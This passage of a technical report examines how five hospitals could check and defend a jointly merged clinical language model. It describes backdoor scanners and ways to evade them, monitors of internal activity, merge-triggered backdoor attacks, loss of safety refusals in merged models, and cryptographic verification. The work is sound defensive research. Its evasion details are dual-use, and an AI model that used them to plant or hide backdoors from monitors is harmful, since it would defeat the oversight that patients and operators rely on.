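A scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger phrase, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the full phrase. They tested mainly fixed phrases, and a backdoor that responds to a topic may leave no recurring text to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to it. The experiment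 tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the full procedure, but it suggests that a trigger such as "any note about this disease" would be hard to recover. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

The scanner also creates a privacy problem for the five hospitals, because its first step is a form of data extraction. If the health agency scans Hospital E's model, the output may include patients' notes. Hospital E could run the scan itself, but the agency would then have to trust the result E reports.

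### Inspecting weights and internal activity

Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It calculates how strongly the early-layer part of the task vector acts on each token. The raw scores are of little use because fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean fine-tuned models to find tokens with unusual scores.

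The method's highest-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar tested on two small models. With the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, it was "ledger". The method also wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained with a different procedure from the reference models. Rescaling the weight changes to a common overall size removed both false alarms.

The hospitals could use one another's contributions as reference models, as long as most are honest. Hospital E might still look suspicious, because its training would strengthen the model's response to drug names that rarely appear in the other hospitals' notes.

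An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep this measurement low, and the method failed to identify the trigger in any of them. The backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy did not change. The experiments also used a synthetic task and models of at most about a billion parameters. Khilar cites TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection, which concluded that weight analysis works best on small models and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

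Other detectors examine internal activity, the values a network computes while processing an input. *EntropyScan* (2026) examines how models that process both images and text distribute their attention over an image. In a test on 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, it detected 97.3% of the backdoored ones and raised no false alarms. The clean models had been tuned in the same way as the backdoored ones, but five hospitals' models would differ for many reasons unrelated to backdoors.

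A monitor can also watch a model in use and raise an alarm when a trigger arrives. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect that it was about to misbehave, without needing examples of the trigger. They scored above 99% on a scale where 50% means guessing. The paper cautions that the result may not hold for other model families or for backdoors trained to avoid a known monitor.

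Testers may find the internal activity linked to a backdoor and still be unable to switch the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with known triggers from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of the internal features that detected the trigger did not control the backdoor behaviour.

### What the undetectability theorem means for scanners

Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a classifier can contain a backdoor that no practical detector can find. In their setting, a dishonest trainer delivers a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can slightly alter any input to reverse the classifier's decision. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the classifier from one trained honestly. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

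They proved two results:

- **Testing by queries.** If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient tester can recognise from inputs and outputs alone. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist.
- **Reading the weights.** If certain mathematical problems about lattices are hard, there are backdoors that remain undetectable even to a tester who can see every weight. This proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained by a method called random Fourier features. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers.

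Despite the query result, the health agency might still detect the backdoor if it holds the weights, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide that backdoor from someone who inspects the weights. They describe the weight-reading result as a proof of concept because developers normally train all of a network's layers. Whether the backdoor would survive such training is an open question. Khilar notes that later proofs cover pretrained image models and some deeper networks. All these proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights, which someone who only plants false notes at Hospital E cannot do. The proofs also do not cover what happens when an aggregator averages the backdoored weights with others.

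Despite these theorems, a practical scanner can still find carelessly made backdoors, backdoors from tampered data, and attacks that the scanner's designers anticipated. But a clean result cannot prove that a contribution from someone the hospitals do not trust is safe. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying the training instead, including the random numbers it used.

### Why safe contributions can make an unsafe model

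Even perfect tests of every contribution would not establish that the merged model is safe. Suppose a model stops flagging urgent cases once a certain weight rises by more than 1. Hospitals C and D each raise it by 0.6, so both their models pass. If the agency adds both task vectors with a coefficient of 1, the weight rises by 1.2 and the merged model stops flagging urgent cases.

With coefficients of one half, the weight would rise by only 0.6. But averaging does not guarantee safety. Suppose the strength of a safeguard is the product of two weights. Both weights are 1 in one model and −1 in the other, so the safeguard has a strength of 1 in each model. Averaging the models makes both weights 0, which reduces the safeguard's strength to 0.

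This can also happen on purpose. In *From Purity to Peril*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced models that seemed harmless when tested separately but misbehaved once merged.

### Losing safety behaviour by accident

In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model, to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-point scale, and another to refuse harmful requests even when the wording disguised them. They then merged the two safety models with equal coefficients, using four common methods.

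| Model | Harm graded correctly | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Merged by plain averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Merged with SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| Merged with TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| Merged with DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

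A tester who measured only refusals would have approved all four merged models, although none of them could still grade harm. The task vector for refusals was four to five times larger than the one for grading harm in every layer, though the two did not point in opposite directions. The refusal model had also trained on about 29 times as many examples as the grading model.

Making the training more equal, with 9,000 examples for each model, did not solve the problem. Three of the methods still gave at most 10.5% correct grades. DARE-TIES reached 20.0%, but its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. The study used only one pair of models, with a billion parameters each, so it does not show how often such losses occur. However, it suggests that if Hospital E's task vector is much smaller than Hospital A's, the merged model could lose a precaution that only E had taught it.

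The effect of merging also depends on the starting model. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, built 120 merged models from three open language models, adding either a harmless mathematics skill or a version trained not to refuse. Mistral complied with 48% of a fixed set of harmful requests before merging, and with between 51% and 65% after either addition. The mathematics skill seemed to make Llama and Qwen safer, but the researchers attribute most of this improvement to how they scored the answers.

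The mathematics versions of Llama and Qwen looked similarly safe on the fixed requests. When the researchers reworded the requests using publicly known methods for getting around refusals, Qwen's versions complied with 66–76% of them and Llama's with 22–24%. Merging may not have caused Qwen's weakness, because under a different automated attack the original Qwen model complied with 48% of requests and its mathematics versions with 28–38%. If the hospitals don't test the starting model, they could blame a contributor for a weakness that model already had.

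Counting refusals can also miss partial failures. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that refused a harmful request and then discussed the harmful behaviour at length. In a hospital, safe behaviour also includes admitting uncertainty and getting facts right. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as an open problem to merge medical expertise without weakening such safeguards.

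### Files that run code when opened

Before testing a contribution, the agency has to load it, and some file formats make this step dangerous. Pickle, a common Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), someone who controls those instructions can make the computer run any code when it loads the file. A malicious contributor could use such a file to take over the agency's computer and copy the other hospitals' models, even if the weights inside were good.

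Pickle files remain common. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent, popular collections of files on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, and found 9,544 pickle files in 929 of those collections. The platform had scan results for 8,859 of these files and labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Because a third of the scanned files are labelled "caution", users often have to decide for themselves whether to trust a file.

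*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists PyTorch's usual saving function, joblib and HDF5 among the other formats that can hide code. SafeTensors avoids the problem by storing only the numbers and a description of their layout. *PickleBall* (2025) found that developers who convert a model to SafeTensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one.

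The agency should therefore accept only SafeTensors or a similar format, reject any accompanying pickle files or programs, and open contributions on an isolated computer. A safe format protects the computer but does not make the weights trustworthy.

### What a sound test plan covers

The hospitals should test the starting model, each contribution, the merged model, and versions of the merged model that each leave out one contributor. The tests should include cases that no contributor has seen and both fixed and reworded requests, with separate results for small groups of patients. Hospital E may not have 299 suitable test notes for its rarest conditions, in which case even a perfect score would leave considerable uncertainty.

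Each contribution is still worth testing before the merge, because merging can dilute an ordinary backdoor and make it harder to find. But only tests of the merged model can reveal problems that arise from the combination. The agency should repeat those tests whenever the coefficients or the membership change, since either change can push a weight over a threshold.

Leave-one-out testing helps trace a problem to its source. In the example with a limit of 1, the full model has a change of 1.2 and fails. It passes when either C or D is removed but still fails when A, B or E is removed, so the problem must involve both C and D. The agency has to keep the remaining coefficients fixed, because otherwise removing one hospital would also strengthen the others' changes.

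The method can miss a problem with several sources. If E also contributes 0.6, the total is 1.8, and removing any one hospital leaves at least 1.2, so every version fails and no single hospital stands out. The agency could then leave out two hospitals at a time, which takes ten more merges. Five contributions allow only 31 combinations, so in one-shot merging the agency could test them all.

Leave-one-out testing can also help when nobody knows what misbehaviour to look for. The agency could run the full model and the version without E on many notes, and ask clinicians to review the notes on which they disagree. Many of the disagreements would concern E's rare disease, where E's contribution is meant to change the output. A backdoor would show up only if the notes happened to contain its trigger.

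Leaving out one hospital takes little work in one-shot merging or with an assembled model, but in federated averaging the agency would have to repeat the whole joint training without that hospital.

These tests also conflict with secure aggregation, because comparing the merged weights with and without Hospital E exposes its task vector. Only a party that the hospitals already trust with their individual contributions can safely hold all the merged versions. Otherwise, the hospitals need a protected system that merges and tests the models and releases only the scores.

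## Limiting the influence of a single contribution

Since testing can miss a poisoned contribution, the health agency can also use robust aggregation, a combining rule designed to limit the influence of any one contribution. The rule uses only the submitted numbers, so the agency doesn't have to know the trigger or the attacker's aim. For the same reason, the rule can treat an honest hospital with unusual numbers as an attacker.

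### Four rules and one bad submission

Suppose again that four honest hospitals submit changes of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0 to one weight, and a malicious hospital submits −9 to lower the average to −1.

Differentially private training clips gradients, and clipping can also limit whole contributions. If the maximum size is 2, the −9 becomes −2 and the average is (4.0 − 2) / 5 = 0.4. In a real model, the limit usually applies to the length of the whole task vector.

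For each weight, the coordinate-wise median sorts the submitted values and keeps the middle one. Here the sorted values are −9, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, so the result is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the attacker had sent −9,000,000 instead of −9.

The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest submissions and averages the rest. Without −9 and 1.2, the average is 0.93.

Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Stainer introduced in 2017, compares whole contributions. To withstand f attackers among n contributors, the agency scores each contribution by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. With five hospitals and one attacker, it uses two neighbours. Each 1.0 scores 0.04, the 0.8 and the 1.2 score 0.08, and the −9 scores 196.04. Krum selects a contribution with the lowest score, here 1.0.

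Krum is poorly suited to institutions because its result is a single hospital's contribution. The other four hospitals gain only that hospital's model from merging, and anyone who has the starting model can subtract it from the merged model to obtain the selected hospital's complete task vector. A variant called Multi-Krum reduces both problems by averaging several low-scoring contributions.

Taking the median of each weight can discard what honest hospitals have learned. Suppose three hospitals each raise a different weight by 1 and leave the other two alone. For every weight, the submitted changes are 1, 0 and 0, so the median is 0 and the merged model includes none of their changes. A plain average would have kept a third of each change.

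### How many attackers a rule can withstand

All these rules except clipping fail abruptly when there are too many attackers. The median of five submissions withstands two attackers, but if three hospitals send −9, the median is −9.

A trimmed mean that drops one submission from each end withstands only one attacker. If the hospital that sent 1.2 also switches to −9, the agency drops one −9 and one 1.0, and the average of the rest is −2.4. Krum needs more than 2f + 2 contributors to guard against f attackers, so it needs at least five hospitals for one attacker and seven for two. Clipping has no such threshold, but each additional attacker shifts the average further. With a limit of 2, a second attacker lowers the average from 0.4 to −0.24.

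The agency has to count sources of corruption rather than dishonest managers. If three honest hospitals out of five buy mislabelled notes from the same supplier, they form a majority, and taking the median then prevents the other two from correcting the error.

### When an honest hospital looks like an attacker

These rules also assume that honest contributions resemble each other. Suppose the fifth hospital is an honest children's hospital that submits −0.5. A pulse that would be alarming in an adult can be normal in an infant, so training on this hospital's notes may well produce a change in the opposite direction.

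| Rule | Result if the fifth hospital maliciously submits −9 | Result if the fifth hospital honestly submits −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −1.0 | 0.7 |
| Mean after clipping to size 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum give the children's hospital the same influence as the attacker. The median would also have been 1.0 without the hospital, so its patients get a model fitted to adults. Clipping does not reduce the hospital's influence, because its value of −0.5 is unusual but not large.

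More data does not solve this problem. In their 2018 analysis of the median and the trimmed mean, Yin, Chen, Ramchandran and Bartlett assumed that all honest contributors draw their data from the same distribution. Under that assumption, honest contributions differ only by chance, and the differences shrink as each contributor collects more records. A children's hospital draws its notes from a different distribution, so it would still submit something close to −0.5 even if it had ten times as many.

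### The error that no rule can avoid

A better rule cannot fully solve the problem either. Suppose the agency receives 1.0 from each of four hospitals and −0.5 from a fifth, and knows that at most one hospital is malicious. It wants the average of the honest contributions.

If the children's hospital is malicious, the honest hospitals all agree and the right answer is 1.0. If one of the others is malicious and submitted 1.0 to blend in, the honest contributions are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and −0.5, and the right answer is their average, 0.625. The agency receives the same five numbers in both cases, so any rule must give the same answer. A rule that returns 1.0 in the first case is therefore off by 0.375 in the second, which is 0.58 times the standard deviation of the honest contributions (about 0.65).

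Allouah and colleagues proved the general version in 2023. They considered rules that promise to keep the squared error below some multiple of the variance among honest contributions. With f attackers among n contributors, no rule can promise a multiple smaller than

f / (n − 2f)

| Contributors | Attackers | Smallest error a rule can guarantee, in standard deviations of the honest contributions |
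|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.41 |

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed in 2022 that additional rounds of federated training cannot reduce error below a floor that rises with the share of attackers and with the variance among honest contributors.

The limit describes the worst case, and a less skilled attacker will do less harm. But it shows why robust aggregation is weaker for five hospitals than for a hundred phones. One malicious hospital makes up a fifth of the group, and the honest hospitals may differ greatly from one another.

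The agency knows who the institutions are, an advantage the theorem leaves out. It can therefore use the median to flag unusual models rather than to combine them. If the mean and the median differ sharply, it can ask the children's hospital for an explanation and test the hospital's model on children's notes. An attacker could invent a plausible explanation, but the hospital's patients would no longer lose their influence automatically.

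### Diluting a backdoor with clean models

The rules above were mostly developed for training over many rounds. For one-shot merging, researchers have proposed defences meant to weaken a backdoor in the merged weights.

The simplest way to limit one model's influence is to rely on the honest models merged with it. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged ten image classifiers, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The classifiers were all trained for the same task, which is closer to the hospitals' situation than a merge of unrelated tasks. When one classifier contained an ordinary backdoor, the backdoor worked in only 0.2–0.3% of cases after merging. BadMerging, the attack designed to survive merging, still worked in 27% of cases on one image collection and 84% on another.

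A defender can also train a clean model specifically to dilute a backdoor. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues consider a user who has paid an outside company to fine-tune a language model and doesn't trust the result. The user fine-tunes a second copy with LoRA on a tenth of the data, known to be clean, and merges the two models. In one test, the models recognised emotions in short messages, and the backdoor needed several trigger words at once. Merging alone cut the attack success rate from 100% to 12.9% on Llama-2 and to 1.8% on a DeepSeek model. When the researchers also added dictionary definitions of important words to each input, the rates fell to 3.1% and 1.2%, with no loss of accuracy on normal messages.

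The health agency has no clinical notes, so it could not train such a model. Chen and colleagues tried replacing the clean data with 1,600 examples written by GPT-5. With these examples, the attack success rate on Llama-2 was 6.7%, but accuracy was 86.2% instead of 92.9%. For clinical notes on a rare disease, artificial examples might lower accuracy even more.

Merging can dilute backdoors even if both models are compromised. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) merged backdoored language models that grade other models' answers, and report in *BadJudge* that attack success fell to nearly 0%. Their backdoors came from poisoned training data and were not built to survive a merge.

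An attacker who expects dilution can prepare for it by subtracting a clean model from the backdoored one. Chen and colleagues tested this attack against the full defence. Their results table gives a success rate of 15.3%, although their text gives 8.59%. Both figures are well above the original 3.1%.

Measurements in *RogueMerge* help explain why stronger attacks survive. The similarity between a backdoor's weight changes and honest task vectors averaged −0.01, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Honest contributions therefore cancel very little of the backdoor. They mostly reduce its share of the merge, and an attacker can train the backdoor to work at a reduced share.

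### Subtracting a backdoor's direction

Pawlak and colleagues proposed a more active defence. They train two models on the same task, one with a backdoor and one without, and subtract the clean weights from the backdoored ones to get what they call a backdoor vector. Adding this vector to a clean model installs the backdoor, and subtracting it from a backdoored model weakens the backdoor.

A defender doesn't know the attacker's backdoor vector but can make its own. In the tests, the defender planted a backdoor triggered by a white square, calculated the resulting backdoor vector and subtracted it during the merge. This can help because different backdoors change the weights in partly the same direction.

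The table shows the results for the ten-model merge. The same researchers designed the stronger attack, in which the attacker combines several versions of a backdoor and keeps only the weight changes that have the same sign in all of them.

| Image collection and attack | Attack success without defence | Attack success after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, BadMerging | 27.3% | 20.7% |
| ImageNet100, BadMerging | 84.0% | 66.8% |
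| CIFAR100, stronger attack | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| ImageNet100, stronger attack | 99.99% | 99.83% |

Subtraction reduced accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points in every case, but it left most of the attack in place. The backdoor still worked two times out of three, which is a serious fault.

BadMerging tunes its trigger to a weakness in the public starting model. Pawlak and colleagues also found that such triggers had some effect on the starting model itself and remained effective after a merge of only clean models. Screening out the malicious contribution would therefore not make the merged model immune to the trigger. The hospitals would have to repair or replace the starting model.

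### Correcting the model's internal features

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, argue that subtracting weights is too crude, because the same weights can serve both the backdoor and the model's ordinary work. Their defence looks at features, the internal values that a model computes from a picture before it chooses a label. It works in two stages:

1. The defender takes 10,000 public photographs and learns to divide the merged model's features into a part that is useful for correct labels and a part that is not. It then learns a small change to the pictures that strongly affects only the second part, as a trigger might.
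2. It trains a correction model to label the changed pictures properly, and merges this model with the suspect one. During training, it also checks mixtures of the two models' features, so that the correction works at different merging coefficients.

The researchers tested the defence on a merge of six image classifiers for different tasks, one of which carried the BadMerging backdoor. Attack success on the targeted task fell from 98.4% to 0.5%. Average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 58.7%, with the loss spread very unevenly.

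| Task | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Cars | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Scenes | 65.0% | 64.9% |
| Satellite images | 62.2% | 45.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43.1% | 33.3% |
| Pets | 85.4% | 85.1% |

One possible reason is that satellite images and traffic signs look least like the public photographs used for the correction. If so, a correction based on public text could damage the clinical skills the hospitals joined to gain.

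Zhu and colleagues re-tested the subtraction defence in the same six-task merge. The attack success rate was 64.2%, close to the earlier result, but average accuracy dropped to 42.9%. Pawlak and colleagues had merged ten models for one task, which may explain much of the difference in accuracy loss. The strength of the subtraction may also have differed.

They then designed an attack against their own defence. It makes the backdoor's features resemble those of normal pictures in the attacker's chosen class, so the two are harder to separate. The attack worked in almost 100% of cases without a defence, in 80.1% after subtraction and in 2.4% after feature correction. The last result is encouraging, but an outside attacker would have more reason to keep looking for a weakness.

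The subtraction and feature-correction results come only from image classifiers. Both methods would need new tests on language models, where *RogueMerge* reports that existing defences either failed against its attacks or reduced ordinary performance too much. For now, the hospitals can use merge-time defences to make an attack harder, but planning to use one does not justify accepting a suspect contribution.

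### Why hiding contributions prevents screening

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum require someone to compare the individual contributions. Secure aggregation is designed to prevent this, and the agency cannot calculate a median from the total alone.

The hospitals could form smaller groups and reveal a sum for each. If the hospitals that submitted 1.0 and 1.2 form one group and the other three form another, the sums are 2.2 and −7.2, or 1.1 and −2.4 per hospital. The agency learns that something is wrong in the larger group, but rejecting that group would remove two honest hospitals too. Each contribution would also be hidden among only two or three instead of five, and in the group of two, each hospital could calculate the other's contribution by subtracting its own from the sum.

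General secure computation could calculate the median for each weight without revealing the other submissions. However, a sum blends all five hospitals' values, whereas the median is one hospital's exact value. Every weight in the merged model would therefore come from a single hospital, although nobody would be told which one.

Clipping is easier to combine with secrecy, because each hospital can clip its own contribution before masking it. But a malicious hospital will skip this step unless it has to prove that it clipped.

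### Proving that a hidden number is small

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A zero-knowledge range proof shows that a hidden number lies between two limits.

Suppose the hospitals count weight changes in tenths and allow anything from −1.6 to 1.5, which gives 32 possible values. A hospital that wants to submit 1.2 proceeds as follows:

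1. It turns 1.2 into 12 tenths and adds 16, so that all permitted values run from 0 to 31. The result is 28.
2. It writes 28 in binary as 11100, because 16 + 8 + 4 = 28.
3. It sends a commitment to the number and to each of the five digits. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the agency cannot read the content, and the hospital cannot change it later.
4. It proves that each hidden digit is 0 or 1, and that the digits add up to the hidden number when weighted by 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

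Five binary digits can only represent numbers from 0 to 31, so the proof shows that the number is in that range. To submit −9, a hospital would have to represent −90 + 16 = −74, which is impossible with five binary digits.

The proof must cover the same number that goes into the masked sum. Otherwise, a hospital could prove that 1.2 is within the limit and then send −9. If the hospitals weight their updates by their number of notes, the limit should apply to the weighted update. Limiting only the unweighted update would let a hospital gain influence by claiming more notes than it has.

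To limit the length of a whole contribution, the hospital proves that the sum of its squared entries is below a maximum. Three systems combine such checks with secure aggregation:

- RoFL, which Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues presented in 2023, can enforce a limit on each weight or on the length of the whole update, with a single server.
- EIFFeL, which Roy Chowdhury, Guo, Jha and van der Maaten presented in 2022, allows any check that the participants can write as a computation. The contributors help to verify one another's hidden updates, and the protocol leaves out those that fail. With 100 contributors, 10% of them malicious, a round of training a digit-recognition model took 2.4 seconds.
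- ACORN, which Bell, Gascón and colleagues presented in 2023, focuses on efficiency. Its checks added about 10% to the amount of data sent. A contributor needed less than 80 seconds of computing to process 250,000 numbers of 16 bits each.

These tests used far fewer weights than a large language model has. According to *RogueMerge*, Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion weights, and a LoRA addition to it has about 60 million. If ACORN's computing time grows in proportion, the 80 seconds it takes for 250,000 numbers would become a little over five hours for the LoRA addition and about a month for the full model. Five hours is acceptable for a single merge, but inconvenient if the hospitals have to repeat the computation every round. Faster computers would reduce the time, and the work can probably be split among several machines.

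The hospitals also have to choose the limit before they see the contributions, and honest contributions can differ greatly in size. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge of two safety models, one task vector was four to five times larger than the other. A limit high enough for the larger vector would let a malicious hospital send one several times the size of the smaller vector. A lower limit would shrink what the larger contributor had learned.

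### Small contributions that still do harm

A valid range proof shows that a contribution is small but doesn't restrict its direction, so a small contribution can still carry a backdoor.

In a model with a million weights, an honest hospital that changes every weight by 0.001 submits a task vector of length 1. A malicious hospital could change only 100 weights by 0.1 each and also submit a vector of length 1. A separate limit of 0.01 on each weight would block this, but changing 10,000 weights by 0.01 would satisfy both that limit and a length limit of 1. Whether such a change creates a backdoor depends on the model, but neither limit rules it out.

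Tampered data poses the same problem even without deception about size. If someone plants a few hundred false notes at Hospital E, the hospital's usual training produces an update that looks normal. The hospital can clip that update correctly and prove that it did so.

Small effects can also build up over rounds. With a clipping limit of 2 and five equally weighted hospitals, one attacker can move the average by up to 0.4 per round, or 3.2 over eight rounds if the other hospitals' training does not counteract the shift. Adding noise after clipping would help hide a single hospital's influence, but with only five contributors the noise would overwhelm the model.

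Lycklama and colleagues found that limiting the size of contributions stops some severe attacks but not those aimed at rare inputs. They attribute this to models' need to learn from unusual examples. If a single hospital can teach the merged model about a rare disease through a contribution of permitted size, a malicious hospital can teach it something false about that disease in the same way. A limit strict enough to stop the malicious hospital would also stop the model from learning about the disease from an honest one.

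Some attacks are even harder for a screening rule to detect. *From Purity to Peril* described models that misbehave only after merging, but its attacker controlled all of them. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) covers the more realistic case in which the attacker supplies one apparently safe model and controls none of the others. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) notes that defenders can look for triggers such as visible patches and rare words. Its attack, TrojanMerge, instead targets the merged model's safety behaviour as a whole. Even if the agency measured the size of such a contribution, compared it with the others and tested it alone, it might find the harm only by testing the merged model.

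## What proofs and attested hardware can verify

A range proof establishes only the size of a hidden contribution. When the health agency calls a merged model "verified", the hospitals should therefore ask which claim it means. The word can refer to four claims, and each needs its own method of verification.

| Claim | Methods that can support it |
|---|---|
| Hospital E sent this file | Digital signature |
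| The agency combined the files by the agreed rule | Repeating the merge, commitments that add up, attested hardware |
| Hospital E ran the agreed training on the data it committed to | Rerunning saved steps, zero-knowledge proof of training, attested hardware |
| Hospital E's data were sound | Site audits and records of where the data came from |

Cryptography and hardware can support every claim except the one about the data, because a program that receives a clinical note cannot check whether the patient had the symptoms described in it.

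### Signatures and commitments

To sign a file, Hospital E computes the file's fingerprint and combines it with a private key that only E holds. Anyone with E's public key can check that the signature matches the file and the key. If the agency replaces E's model, the check fails.

E should sign the weights together with the round number, the number of notes and the fingerprint of the starting model. Without the round number, a dishonest agency could present E's update from round two again in round six. An intruder who controls E's computers may be able to use its private key, so a valid signature identifies the key that signed the file but not who used it.

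The sealed-envelope commitments behind range proofs can also hold a whole file. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) call a commitment's two properties binding (E cannot change the content) and hiding (nobody else can read it). One simple way to commit to a file is to attach a long random number and publish the fingerprint of the two together. Hiding depends on the random number. If E committed to its number of notes by publishing only the fingerprint of "50,000", anyone could compute the fingerprint of every number up to a million and find the match.

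Ellrott and colleagues recommend that projects give code and data version labels, such as ones computed from file fingerprints, and record them with every trained model. If E signs these records and commits to its notes before training, it cannot later claim to have used a different collection.

### Checking the merge

The simplest check on the agency is to repeat its work. If the hospitals allow an auditor to see the signed contributions, the auditor can run the agreed merging rule and compare the result's fingerprint with that of the agency's model. The hospitals must fix details such as the order of addition in advance, because computers round fractions and can get slightly different totals if the order changes. A method that drops weight changes at random also needs a published random seed.

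An assembled model is even easier to check. Each hospital confirms that its own expert and router embedding appear unchanged in the finished files. If the agency tuned the router afterwards, someone also has to repeat that tuning to check it.

When secure aggregation hides the contributions, the hospitals can use commitments that add up. Torben Pedersen published the standard construction in 1991. In a miniature version, a hospital with value v picks a random number r and publishes

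commitment = 2^v × 3^r, modulo 47

Hospitals A, B and C again hold 4, 7 and 1.

| Hospital | Value | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 34 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 24 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the product of the three commitments is a commitment to the sum of the values. Here 34 × 24 × 7 is 25 modulo 47. The agency announces the total value, 12, and the total of the random numbers, 10, which it also learned through secure aggregation. Anyone can confirm that 2^12 × 3^10 is 25 modulo 47. If the agency announced 13 with the same random total, the result would be 3 instead of 25, and the hospitals would know something was wrong.

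With numbers this small, a cheat could search for another pair that fits. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a feasible way to do this. The hospitals also need a signed list of all the commitments, because otherwise the agency could leave E out and give a correct sum of the other four.

### Rerunning saved training steps

Training takes far more computation than merging and uses data that the verifier may not be allowed to see. Jia and colleagues proposed an early way to check training in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). During training, the contributor saves the weights at intervals and records which examples it used. A verifier chooses some intervals, repeats the training steps from the saved weights, and compares the result with the next saved weights.

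The two rarely match exactly, because different chips round numbers differently. The verifier therefore accepts a small error:

error = distance between rerun and saved result / distance the saved weights moved

If the weights moved by 1.0 during an interval and the rerun ends 0.02 away from the saved result, the error is 2%.

Suppose Hospital E divides its 1,000 training steps into 20 intervals and the verifier reruns four at random. The verifier has a 20% chance of choosing the falsified interval if E falsified one, and a 72% chance of choosing at least one if E falsified five. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) notes that reruns take so much computation that a verifier can repeat only a small subset of a large training run. For a fine-tuning run of E's size, checking every interval would take about as much computation as repeating the whole run.

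Researchers soon found ways to forge these records. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) showed that an attacker who could modify the training data could produce a record that passed the checks. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) examined records that passed even though they contained updates honest training could not have produced. The 2023 paper on verification tools added checks that took little enough computation to run on every interval, and its combined methods addressed all the attacks published by then. This is useful progress, but it does not show that the checks would stop a new attack.

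Early commitments make forgery harder. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that the contributor commit to its training data and settings at the start. The contributor does not yet know the final weights, so it cannot construct a false record that leads to them.

Proof-of-learning still has two problems for the hospitals. It was originally a way to show that someone had done the computing work behind a model, and its definition of dishonest forgery covers only methods that take less computing than the original training. A malicious hospital may be willing to use more. The verifier also needs the training examples, which the health agency isn't allowed to see. An auditor could rerun the training steps on Hospital E's premises, or the hospital could prove that it carried them out without revealing its notes.

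### Proving a training run without showing the data

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, Hospital E commits to the starting weights, its notes and the finished weights. For each training step, it proves that it computed the model's outputs, the gradient and the weight change correctly. If each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, the proofs together show that the finished weights came from the agreed training on the committed notes.

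*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that an accepted proof of this kind shows, with a negligible chance of error, that the contributor used only examples from the approved collection, applied every update in order, kept the training settings unchanged, and stayed within agreed quotas. The examples and gradients stay hidden. Because the proof works with rounded numbers, it allows for small numerical differences.

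Such proofs now work for models large enough to be useful to hospitals, but they are still slow. The table combines results from Liao and colleagues with figures from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

| What the contributor proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary training step (Kaizen, 2024) | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| Training with differential privacy (2024) | A classifier of small photographs | Around 100 hours |
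| One LoRA step on one example (zkLoRA, 2025) | Language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters | 4.6 to 13.4 minutes |
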